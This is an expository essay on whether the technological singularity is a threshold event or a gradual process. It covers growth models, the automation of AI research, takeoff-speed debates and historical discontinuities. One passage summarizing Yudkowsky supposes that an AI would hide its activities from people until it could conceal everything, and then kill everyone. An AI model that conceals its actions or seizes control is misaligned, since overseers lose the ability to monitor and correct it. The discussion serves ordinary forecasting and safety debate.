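# Is the singularity a threshold event or a gradual change?

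## What "the singularity" means, as an event and as a process

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical change, driven by technology and above all by artificial intelligence, so large that human affairs could not continue as before. People who expect it disagree about how it happens. Those who hold the threshold view think it begins at a specific point, such as when machines take over AI research or when humans lose control of them, and that change then follows a different course. Those who hold the gradual view think it is a transition spread over many years, tasks and places, with no single decisive moment. The dispute matters in practice because some people announced in 2026 that the singularity had already arrived.

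*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) deliberately defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely, as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

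### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of the singularity is older than the name. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought itself and gave this long, measurable process a date, expecting progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

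The name came from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) is an obituary of the mathematician, who helped to found the theory of computing and died in 1957. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that this acceleration seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but Ulam was summarizing their discussion. His summary does not mention thinking machines, but it contains both halves of the present dispute, an acceleration under way and a limit that it seems to approach.

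In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He pointed out that such a machine could design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

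Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used Ulam's word for the change that Good's machine would bring. By his own account, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints in its entry *Singularity*, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole and predicted that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". The comparison rests on the idea that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down at that centre, as Stephen Hawking wrote in a passage that the Long Now Foundation quotes. Vinge's complaint was partly professional, because he and other novelists could no longer set a believable story a century ahead.

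Ten years later, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, gave the event its best-known form. It describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", caused by the creation of minds greater than human ones. Vinge thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, and that without superhuman intelligence we would get a glut of technology that nobody ever properly absorbed. He expected a runaway faster than any earlier technical revolution, which might surprise even the researchers. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

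Yet much of the same essay describes a process. Vinge expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner, as the singularity approached. He also described a second route, intelligence amplification, in which better networks and interfaces make people and their computers jointly more intelligent. He judged this route probably easier than pure AI, noted that most of the people building it did not recognize it as a route to the singularity, and thought that the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did. A singularity that arrived this way would be hard to date to a particular day.

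In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) starts from the singularity as a process. He defines it as "a future period" of very rapid and deep technological change, and argues that we are already in the early stages of the transition. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Progress in any one technology speeds up and then levels off, but a successor takes over, so overall progress remains exponential. He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000.

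Kurzweil nevertheless names a year, 2045. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls a machine that matches human intelligence "just the precursor"; the singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. In the book, he writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the growth rates stay finite. He writes that the change looks like an abrupt break only from our present, limited standpoint.

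### Three schools and what they share

By 2007, popular discussion had mixed these ideas together, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), separated them into three schools. Each school makes a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive |
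| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Only an equal mind could foresee what such minds do, so the future after them is wholly unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction |

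Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The forecaster denies the strong event horizon by claiming to know what happens after that arrival, and denies the strong intelligence explosion by assuming that Moore's law still holds once machines do the inventing.

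Someone can accept all three core claims and still hold either the threshold view or the gradual view, since none of the claims specifies how fast or how evenly the change comes. The dispute is over the strong claims, which need separate arguments. The strong event-horizon claim looks the hardest to defend. Kurzweil points out that physicists have learned a fair amount about black holes without entering one, and he thinks we can learn something about a world of superior minds by similar reasoning.

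Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, tried to find common ground among accounts of the singularity. From 2009 he and his colleagues brought advocates and critics together at conferences and then in a volume of essays with rebuttals. They first doubted that the notion was coherent, because accounts disagreed even on whether the singularity was an event or a period. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts share three features: acceleration, meaning growth at a rising pace in some quantity such as computing power or economic output; discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history; and superintelligence, whether in machines or in enhanced humans.

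The formula is weakest on discontinuity, which Eden allows to last anything from a few hours to several decades. A turning point that takes decades is close to what the gradual view means by a transition, so the formula covers both sides without settling their disagreement. The term still matters, since the physicist Eric Chaisson, as Eden reports, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but plays down the discontinuity. On a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity.

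### Four things "a discrete event" can mean

The phrase "a discrete event" needs the same treatment as "the singularity", because people use it for at least four different things.

The singularity can mean a jump in capability, in which some measured quantity, such as the length of task an AI system can complete, rises far above its earlier trend.

"The singularity" can mean a change in the rule that produces the growth curve. The curve may still look smooth, with no jump, when the rule changes.

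The singularity can mean a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, whether or not anyone notices it. It can also mean a limit to prediction, a date beyond which people's models of the world stop working. That date depends on the observer's model as well as on the world, so two people may place it differently.

A debt shows how a process can have one of these without the others. Suppose a man owes money at 2 percent interest a month, pays nothing for now, and could never spare more than $1,000 a month. Once the balance passes $50,000, the interest alone exceeds $1,000, and no payment he can make will reduce what he owes. He has passed a point of no return. But the balance did not jump that month, its monthly growth rate did not change, and he could have calculated the date in advance.

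Accounts of the singularity combine the four kinds of event differently. Good's explosion is a change in the law of growth. Vinge adds a limit to prediction and treats it as central. Kurzweil keeps that limit, at least for people without enhanced brains, but denies any jump. Eden explains discontinuity through the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that nothing inside can recross and nobody outside can see past, and so treats the point of no return and the limit to prediction as one thing. The debt example shows that one can occur without the other. Evidence against one kind of event therefore doesn't rule out the others. For example, a smooth chart of AI capability is evidence against a jump, but it can't be used to determine whether people have already lost control.

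### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The change in the law of growth is the most mathematical of the four, and much of the later argument depends on it. Growth is exponential when each doubling takes the same time. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty. After a century the multiple has 31 digits, but it is still finite, as it will be at every later date.

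An exponential curve has no special moment at which it takes off. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive, but where the knee appears depends on the scale of the graph. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the page multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the curve is a straight line.

In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on by halves, infinitely many doublings take 24 months in total.

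| Months elapsed | Size if every doubling takes 12 months | Size if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | no finite value |

In the right-hand column, the size at month t is 24 divided by (24 − t). The percentage growth rate is proportional to size, so it doubles when the size doubles, whereas under exponential growth it stays constant.

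AI could follow such a rule if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, writes A for the level of AI, I for the intelligence of the engineer on the same scale, and k for a constant. While humans are the engineers, AI improves at the rate k × I × A. Human intelligence is fixed, so growth is exponential. When A reaches I, the AI takes over the engineering and A replaces I in the formula. The rate becomes k × A × A, which makes growth hyperbolic. Because A equals I at the handover, both formulas give the same rate at that moment, so the growth law changes without a jump in either the level of AI or its speed of improvement.

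In an illustrative case where computing performance doubles every 18 months and humans start 100 times ahead of machines, the handover comes after about 10 years and performance becomes infinite about 2 years later. Kendiukhov does not offer this as a forecast. Processor speed is a crude measure of intelligence, and the estimates he cites of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

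The more serious uncertainty is about the rule itself. If the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, so that a much smarter engineer is only slightly more productive, the growth rate still rises forever but the curve never reaches infinity. The same is true of Kurzweil's "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Kendiukhov concedes that the exponential trend of the human-led period is compatible with all the candidate rules, so it cannot show which would apply after the handover. Acceleration alone is therefore weak evidence for a threshold.

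No real quantity becomes infinite, so the hyperbolic curve would fail at some point. In the example, the tenth doubling ends about 17 hours before month 24, and every later doubling would have to fit into those 17 hours. Better AI needs experiments and training runs, which take time on a limited stock of chips, and more chips need factories and electricity. Each feedback loop can run only as fast as its slowest necessary step. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the loops by these delays. Software improvement has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train new models, and chip production has the longest, the time it takes to build new fabrication plants.

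Kendiukhov notes that world population followed a hyperbolic trend until about 1970, then left it without coming anywhere near infinity. He therefore treats the infinite value as an idealization that marks a change of regime. The practical effect depends on how many doublings happen before a limit takes hold. Three doublings would make AI eight times better by whatever measure is in use, which institutions might absorb as they have absorbed other technologies. Ten would make it a thousand times better in just under two years.

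## The threshold view: AI research that speeds itself up

The case for a threshold rests on Good's 1965 argument about the ultraintelligent machine. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would also be better at designing machines. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make (reprinted in Kendiukhov).

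The argument needs three premises:

1. People will build AI that is at least as good at AI research as the best human researchers.
2. That AI will produce a successor that is better at AI research than it is.
3. The successor will do the same again, and each round of improvement will take less time than the one before, for many rounds.

People who hold the threshold view today assume less than Good did. He described a machine that outperformed people at everything, but an AI that was good only at AI research could start the loop. Kendiukhov writes that the fast phase in his model could begin before AI matches general human intelligence, if AI is already better than people at developing AI, or if people and AI together outperform either alone.

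The claim that there would be a successor is also fairly easy to accept. By that point human researchers would have improved AI until it matched their own skill, and a lab could run many copies of it, so it would be strange if progress stopped exactly there.

The argument is most likely to fail on the speed of the later rounds, which Good skips over when he writes "unquestionably." Suppose each generation of AI is better than the last, but the gain halves each time, from 50 percent to 25 percent to 12.5 percent and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be 2.4 times as good as the first.

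Yudkowsky expects successive rounds of AI research to speed up because he thinks the speed of human thought sets the present pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells his partly hypothetical exchange with Kurzweil about Moore's law, under which transistor density doubled every year and a half. Yudkowsky asked whether minds a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. They would need about 47 seconds if thinking were the only input, but Astral Codex Ten concedes that other inputs would dominate at such speeds. Yudkowsky also expects better thinking to matter more than faster thinking.

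### The condition for runaway growth

Whether the rounds get shorter depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, compared with how quickly the researchers become better at finding them. A small model makes this exact. Let R be all the research done so far, and let S be the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips. Set both to 1 at the start. Then

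S = R^r

where r is the returns to research, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, doubling R doubles S twice.

While people do the research, R's growth rate depends on how many researchers the labs employ. Once AI does all of the research, better software does more of it per month, so in the model R grows at a rate proportional to S.

For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software doing that research is now twice as good, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Growth runs away if that factor is below 1, which happens when r is greater than 1.

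In this example, the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling makes the work go twice as fast, but the next doubling needs more new research, and how much more depends on r. If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much as the last, so the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into about 41 months. If r is 1, each needs twice as much, so every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, each needs four times as much, so the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

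| Software quality compared with the start | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 20.5 | 24 | 36 |
| 8 times | 26.5 | 36 | 84 |
| 16 times | 30.7 | 48 | 180 |
| 32 times | 33.7 | 60 | 372 |
| 1,024 times | 39.7 | 120 | 12,276 |

The length of the first doubling doesn't distinguish the three cases, but the tenth doubling ends after a little over three years in one, ten years in another and more than a thousand years in the third. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether an early speed-up causes further speed-ups. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that, by naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the present acceleration compounds.

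Improvements get harder to find in all three columns, including the explosive one. In the earlier illustration of hyperbolic growth, each doubling took half as long as the last. The model approaches that extreme only as r grows without limit, where each new unit of research adds the same percentage to quality forever. A runaway doesn't require constant percentage gains. Kendiukhov derives an equivalent condition from a model in which AI grows at a rate proportional to A to the power n, and a runaway occurs whenever n exceeds 1. In terms of r, n equals 2 − 1/r.

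The model leaves out delays from chips and experiments, so in it, software that is ten times better does ten times as much research. In the blog post *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, software developer O’Shei (2026) points out that a faster team can prepare its tests in hours instead of days but can't speed up the tests themselves as much.

Suppose we change the model so that software twice as good speeds up research only 1.41 times, because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. With an r of 2, software then doubles in quality every 12 months, and a runaway requires an r above 2. There must also be some best possible program for a given chip, so r has to fall eventually, however high it starts. However, the model leaves out the new chips that labs keep buying, which would speed progress up.

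### Why the last human step matters

AI already does part of the work of AI research. On the threshold view, the threshold is the point where AI does all of it, because any people still involved limit how fast the research can go.

Suppose a research project consists of steps that must follow one another, and AI makes 90 percent of the work instantaneous. The remaining 10 percent still takes people as long as it always did. The project goes ten times faster, and better AI can't speed it up further unless it takes over more of the steps. If AI does 99 percent, the limit is a hundredfold speedup. People stop limiting the speed only when they have nothing left to do, and it then depends on chips and experiments.

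This changes the shape of growth as well as its speed. If r is still 2 and people would have needed 12 months for the next doubling of software quality, a tenfold speed-up from near-full automation cuts that to 1.2 months. Research then stays at that speed, but each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before, so the next three take 1.7, 2.4 and 3.4 months. With full automation and the same r, the doublings keep getting shorter.

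The burst would bring three doublings in a little over five months, so change could be very fast without anyone crossing the threshold. There would also be some warning, because the speed-up grows from tenfold to twentyfold to a hundredfold as AI's share of the work rises from 90 to 95 to 99 percent. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has long argued for a more gradual course, makes a similar point in the debate with Yudkowsky when he says that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it.

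It is hard to predict which human task AI will take over last. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes the jobs in a lab, including those of theorists, coders, systems engineers who build for full scale, people who look for training data, and safety teams. Coders may soon do their job without writing code. An AI might take longer to learn to negotiate for a collection of undigitized scientific papers. Designing new algorithms had looked like one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it. A task that is hard to automate also matters only if the lab needs it. For example, a lab that could generate its own training data would not need to negotiate for the papers.

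Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives full automation of AI research the importance that Vinge gave to superhuman minds. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that if it happens, "we will cross a Rubicon" into a future that is almost impossible to forecast. He thus expects a limit to prediction at the point where the model's law of growth changes, though the model itself does not imply one.

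Not everyone who holds this view insists on a precise moment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi accepts that recursive self-improvement will not start at a fixed time. He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. This is a weaker claim than saying that capability will jump, and it is closer to the process in the model.

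### From automated coders to experts in everything

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path into milestones. It defines the early ones by what an AI company would rather give up, so it doesn't have to measure intelligence.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People still decide what to build and which ideas to test. TheZvi reports that many in the debate think people remain necessary mainly because of this "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas.

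A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) takes over that part too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has roughly reached this milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without any AI. Such a company might do better still by keeping both, so people could go on contributing for some time after the milestone. But by this definition, the loop could run without them at least as well as the world's best researchers could manage without AI.

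Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate all white-collar work. The step from SAR to TED-AI extends the threshold view from a claim about one industry to a claim about the world. TheZvi reasons that a TED-AI soon follows an SAR because an SAR can build better AIs.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the steps that believers imagine. AI first automates coding and AI research. Within a few months, it generates artificial data and practice environments for the next generation and finds a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does. The new systems can then learn other fields with only a little human data or real-world use to confirm that the method works. AI can transform the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement.

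The learning method is the weakest part of this argument. Programming is an easy place for AI researchers to start because they can check code automatically and already have the experts in-house. Most other jobs offer neither advantage, and Transformer expects AI will probably need new paradigms before it can learn from few examples. The forecasters allow for some delay here. They think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, but Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at only 35 to 65 percent.

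### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing that AI models were held back by their poor ability to learn on the job. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

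He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve any problem in a high school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, by his account, it went from solving obscure open problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each, in 88 hours. He thinks this happened because mathematicians can check answers, so AI can practise over thousands of rounds and learn from every one.

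The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a solved problem largely for the concepts it leads to, while a lab mainly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, even if nobody understands why it works. Working through thousands of candidate ideas would therefore be worth far more to a lab than to a mathematics department.

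His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Several groups already knew about its central technique, attention. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, researchers lacked persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring work, both of which AI has in abundance. But one invention that looks obvious in hindsight is weak evidence that most inventions are.

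The other half of Patel's argument is about speed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him as saying that AI already works about 10 times as fast as people. Because it also works nights and weekends, he says, each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much in a week as a human one. The arithmetic is roughly right, because a full week has 168 hours, a little over four times a 40-hour working week.

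Faster research can bring rapid progress for a while even without a high r. Suppose r is only 0.5, too low for a runaway, and people would have needed 12 months for the next doubling of software quality. If automation multiplies the rate of research by 50, that doubling takes about a week. The next four take two, four, eight and sixteen weeks, so software becomes 32 times better in a little over seven months. The doubling after that takes nearly eight months, and progress keeps slowing. Patel's prediction that one year could bring as much progress as several earlier ones could therefore come true without a self-sustaining explosion, but only if 50 times the work gives nearly 50 times the research. That is doubtful if all the automated researchers have to share the same chips.

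That is also where the comparison with mathematics is weakest. Answers can be checked in both fields, but checking them can take much more time and computing power in AI research. A computer can often check a formal proof quickly, whereas a lab has to train a model to learn whether a new training recipe works, and the most informative tests are often large.

Two weeks later, Patel (2026) answered his readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like this. Patel agrees that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He claims that narrow skill at AI research produces broad improvements. GPT-6 is still narrow by human standards, yet it does basically everything better than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in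 2020. He imagines automated researchers making that much progress in a single year.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. An AI told to improve a number may raise it without getting better at what the number was meant to capture. Patel thinks good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He also proposes testing how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI that has read nothing later than 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that real advances tend to carry over to other tasks. The transformer was built for translation but also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images, and the first reasoning models trained on school mathematics and simple code.

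Wu also said that much of the progress comes from better data, which takes human judgement to produce. Patel had paid for a study of this with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years, and found that the data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and artificial text, which Patel describes as ordinary work for machine learning researchers. If he is right, AI that replaced those researchers would improve the data as well. The study used public datasets, so it can't show how much the leading labs depend on material they buy from doctors, lawyers and other specialists.

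### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that nothing we know of sustains such rapid growth for long, so the claim needs unusually strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, a process can go no faster than its slowest part, and physical resources run out. In fields such as chess, huge increases in computing power have brought only steady, roughly linear gains in performance.

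Thorstad finds that the best-known philosophical defences don't meet this burden. David Chalmers, for instance, argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that this assumes much of what is in dispute. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Good.

Most of the available answers to Thorstad come from people who were not writing about him. The r model already accounts for the point that ideas get harder to find, since they do so whether r is 2 or 0.5. To rule out a runaway, a critic has to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The standard example of ideas getting harder to find is computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18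 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while density doubled about 20 times, which suggests an r of roughly 5. If the chips had been doing the research, an r of 5 would have been more than enough for a runaway.

AI software may be less favourable to such a loop, and the futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical for this reason. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the same blog, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also consider an explosion less likely, after estimating an economic model in which AI ideas are probably getting harder to find. These are the right kind of objection because they try to measure both rates instead of arguing from only one.

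Proponents of the threshold view reply that steady gains in measured performance can have very uneven effects. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games, and a player rated 400 points above can expect about ten. A program that gained 100 points a year would go from the first position to the second in eight years, with no sudden jump in its rating. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example on Yudkowsky's behalf, an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but when it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society.

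Yudkowsky also appeals to evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to science and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a simple change could release a large unused potential. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time and should leave less potential unused. This difference weakens the analogy considerably, but the point about scales doesn't depend on the analogy.

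The objections from bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer in general terms. Kendiukhov sets physical limits aside because they are so far above human intelligence, which is reasonable for the ultimate limits of computation but not for next year's supply of chips. Still, a threshold requires less growth than Thorstad argues against. An explosion that stalled for lack of chips after five doublings would fall well short of the growth he has in mind, but it might still be enough for AI to take over AI research from humans. Informed estimates of how likely this is differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029 at over 50 percent, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20 percent.

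## The gradual view: continuous progress and slow adoption

People who doubt that AI will cross a decisive threshold give three main reasons, often without distinguishing them. AI may improve without jumps, because somebody always builds a weaker version of a system before a stronger one. Intelligence may consist of many separate skills, which developers have to improve one at a time. Or labs may invent things quickly while firms and public bodies take decades to adopt them. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and they lead to very different forecasts. Someone who denies only the jumps can still expect AI to remake the world within a few years, while someone who thinks adoption is slow expects that to take decades, even if labs advance quickly.

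### A worse version comes first

The standard argument against jumps comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Its first premise is that building a worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so someone will have a slightly less powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. Its second premise is that the slightly less powerful AI would change the world almost as much. Christiano supports the second premise with an argument about investment. If a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half that sum six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected enormous profits in the meantime.

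If Christiano is right, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. Researchers call the transition to superintelligence the "takeoff", and they call his forecast "slow takeoff".

He also proposed a test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff therefore includes several years of growth at more than six times today's rate.

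However, output may be a poor warning signal. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI's part of the economy can grow for years while still too small to noticeably affect total output. A simple model from the comments illustrates this by treating AI as a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

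| Years from the point where AI output equals human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| +1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output triples every year throughout, yet the economy looks fairly normal until about two years before AI output matches human output. In the four years before the first one-year doubling, total output rises from 101.2 to 200. That is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. Tripling is therefore close to the dividing line between slow and fast takeoffs. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would grow by only half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. If AI output doubled every year,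 total output would never quite double in a year.

A commenter under the post, evidently Christiano, puts the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30 percent when he proposed it. Almost all of that probability is on cases close to the test's threshold, and he gives less than 10 percent to a truly abrupt leap. He expects people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would raise output earlier and make the takeoff slower. Another commenter thinks this effect is small enough to ignore.

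The test is also hard to meet if timelines are short. Suppose the first one-year doubling came in 2030. A slow takeoff would then require output to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. After ordinary growth of 3 percent in 2026, output would have to grow by about 25 percent in each of the next three years. Anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive by 2030 and transform the economy at once should therefore expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

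### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage in a chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that a new technology always has a precursor but denies that the precursor always has a comparable effect. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it sustained a chain reaction. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added fairly little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go.

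The reactor is the most useful of these examples because its arithmetic is simple. The chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. At 0.999, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the chain dies out. At 1.001, the chain can grow without limit, and after 10,000 generations one neutron has become about 22,000. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to behave like this, so the mediocre self-improvement that Christiano says must come first might precede great self-improvement by only days or hours.

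The same arithmetic also supports Christiano's view. A chain produces about 10 neutrons in total when the number is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so anyone measuring the chains would see them lengthen as the pile approached the threshold. How much warning that gave would depend on how quickly the number was rising, and we can't infer that speed for AI from the analogy.

Yudkowsky also defends his comparison with human evolution against Christiano's objection, arguing that it shows what is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals can also build nuclear plants, and evolving them took fairly few genetic changes. A modest change in design can therefore produce a very wide range of abilities, and AI developers might find such a change too.

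Astral Codex Ten estimates how sudden that would be. About seven million years separate chimpanzees and humans, out of 500 million years of animal evolution, and the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The blog admits that the comparison is forced. Yudkowsky himself observed in 2021 that GPT-3 could handle a wide range of tasks in a shallow way, so GPT-3 is at least a partial example of a worse version coming before a better one.

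Yudkowsky's objection to the test is harder to answer, because it applies even if AI's abilities improve smoothly. Regulators can keep imperfect AI out of the economy for years. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would also have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone. If he is right, the world would see a sudden change even though AI's abilities had grown gradually.

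### How often technologies have jumped

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on a search by the research group AI Impacts for jumps in 37 or 38 trends in the history of technology (the post gives both numbers). The group measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

| Size of the jump | Events found |
|---|---|
| Over 100 years of earlier progress, against a clear trend | 10 |
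| 10 to 100 years, against a clear trend | 5 |
| At least 10 years, against an unclear trend | 48 |

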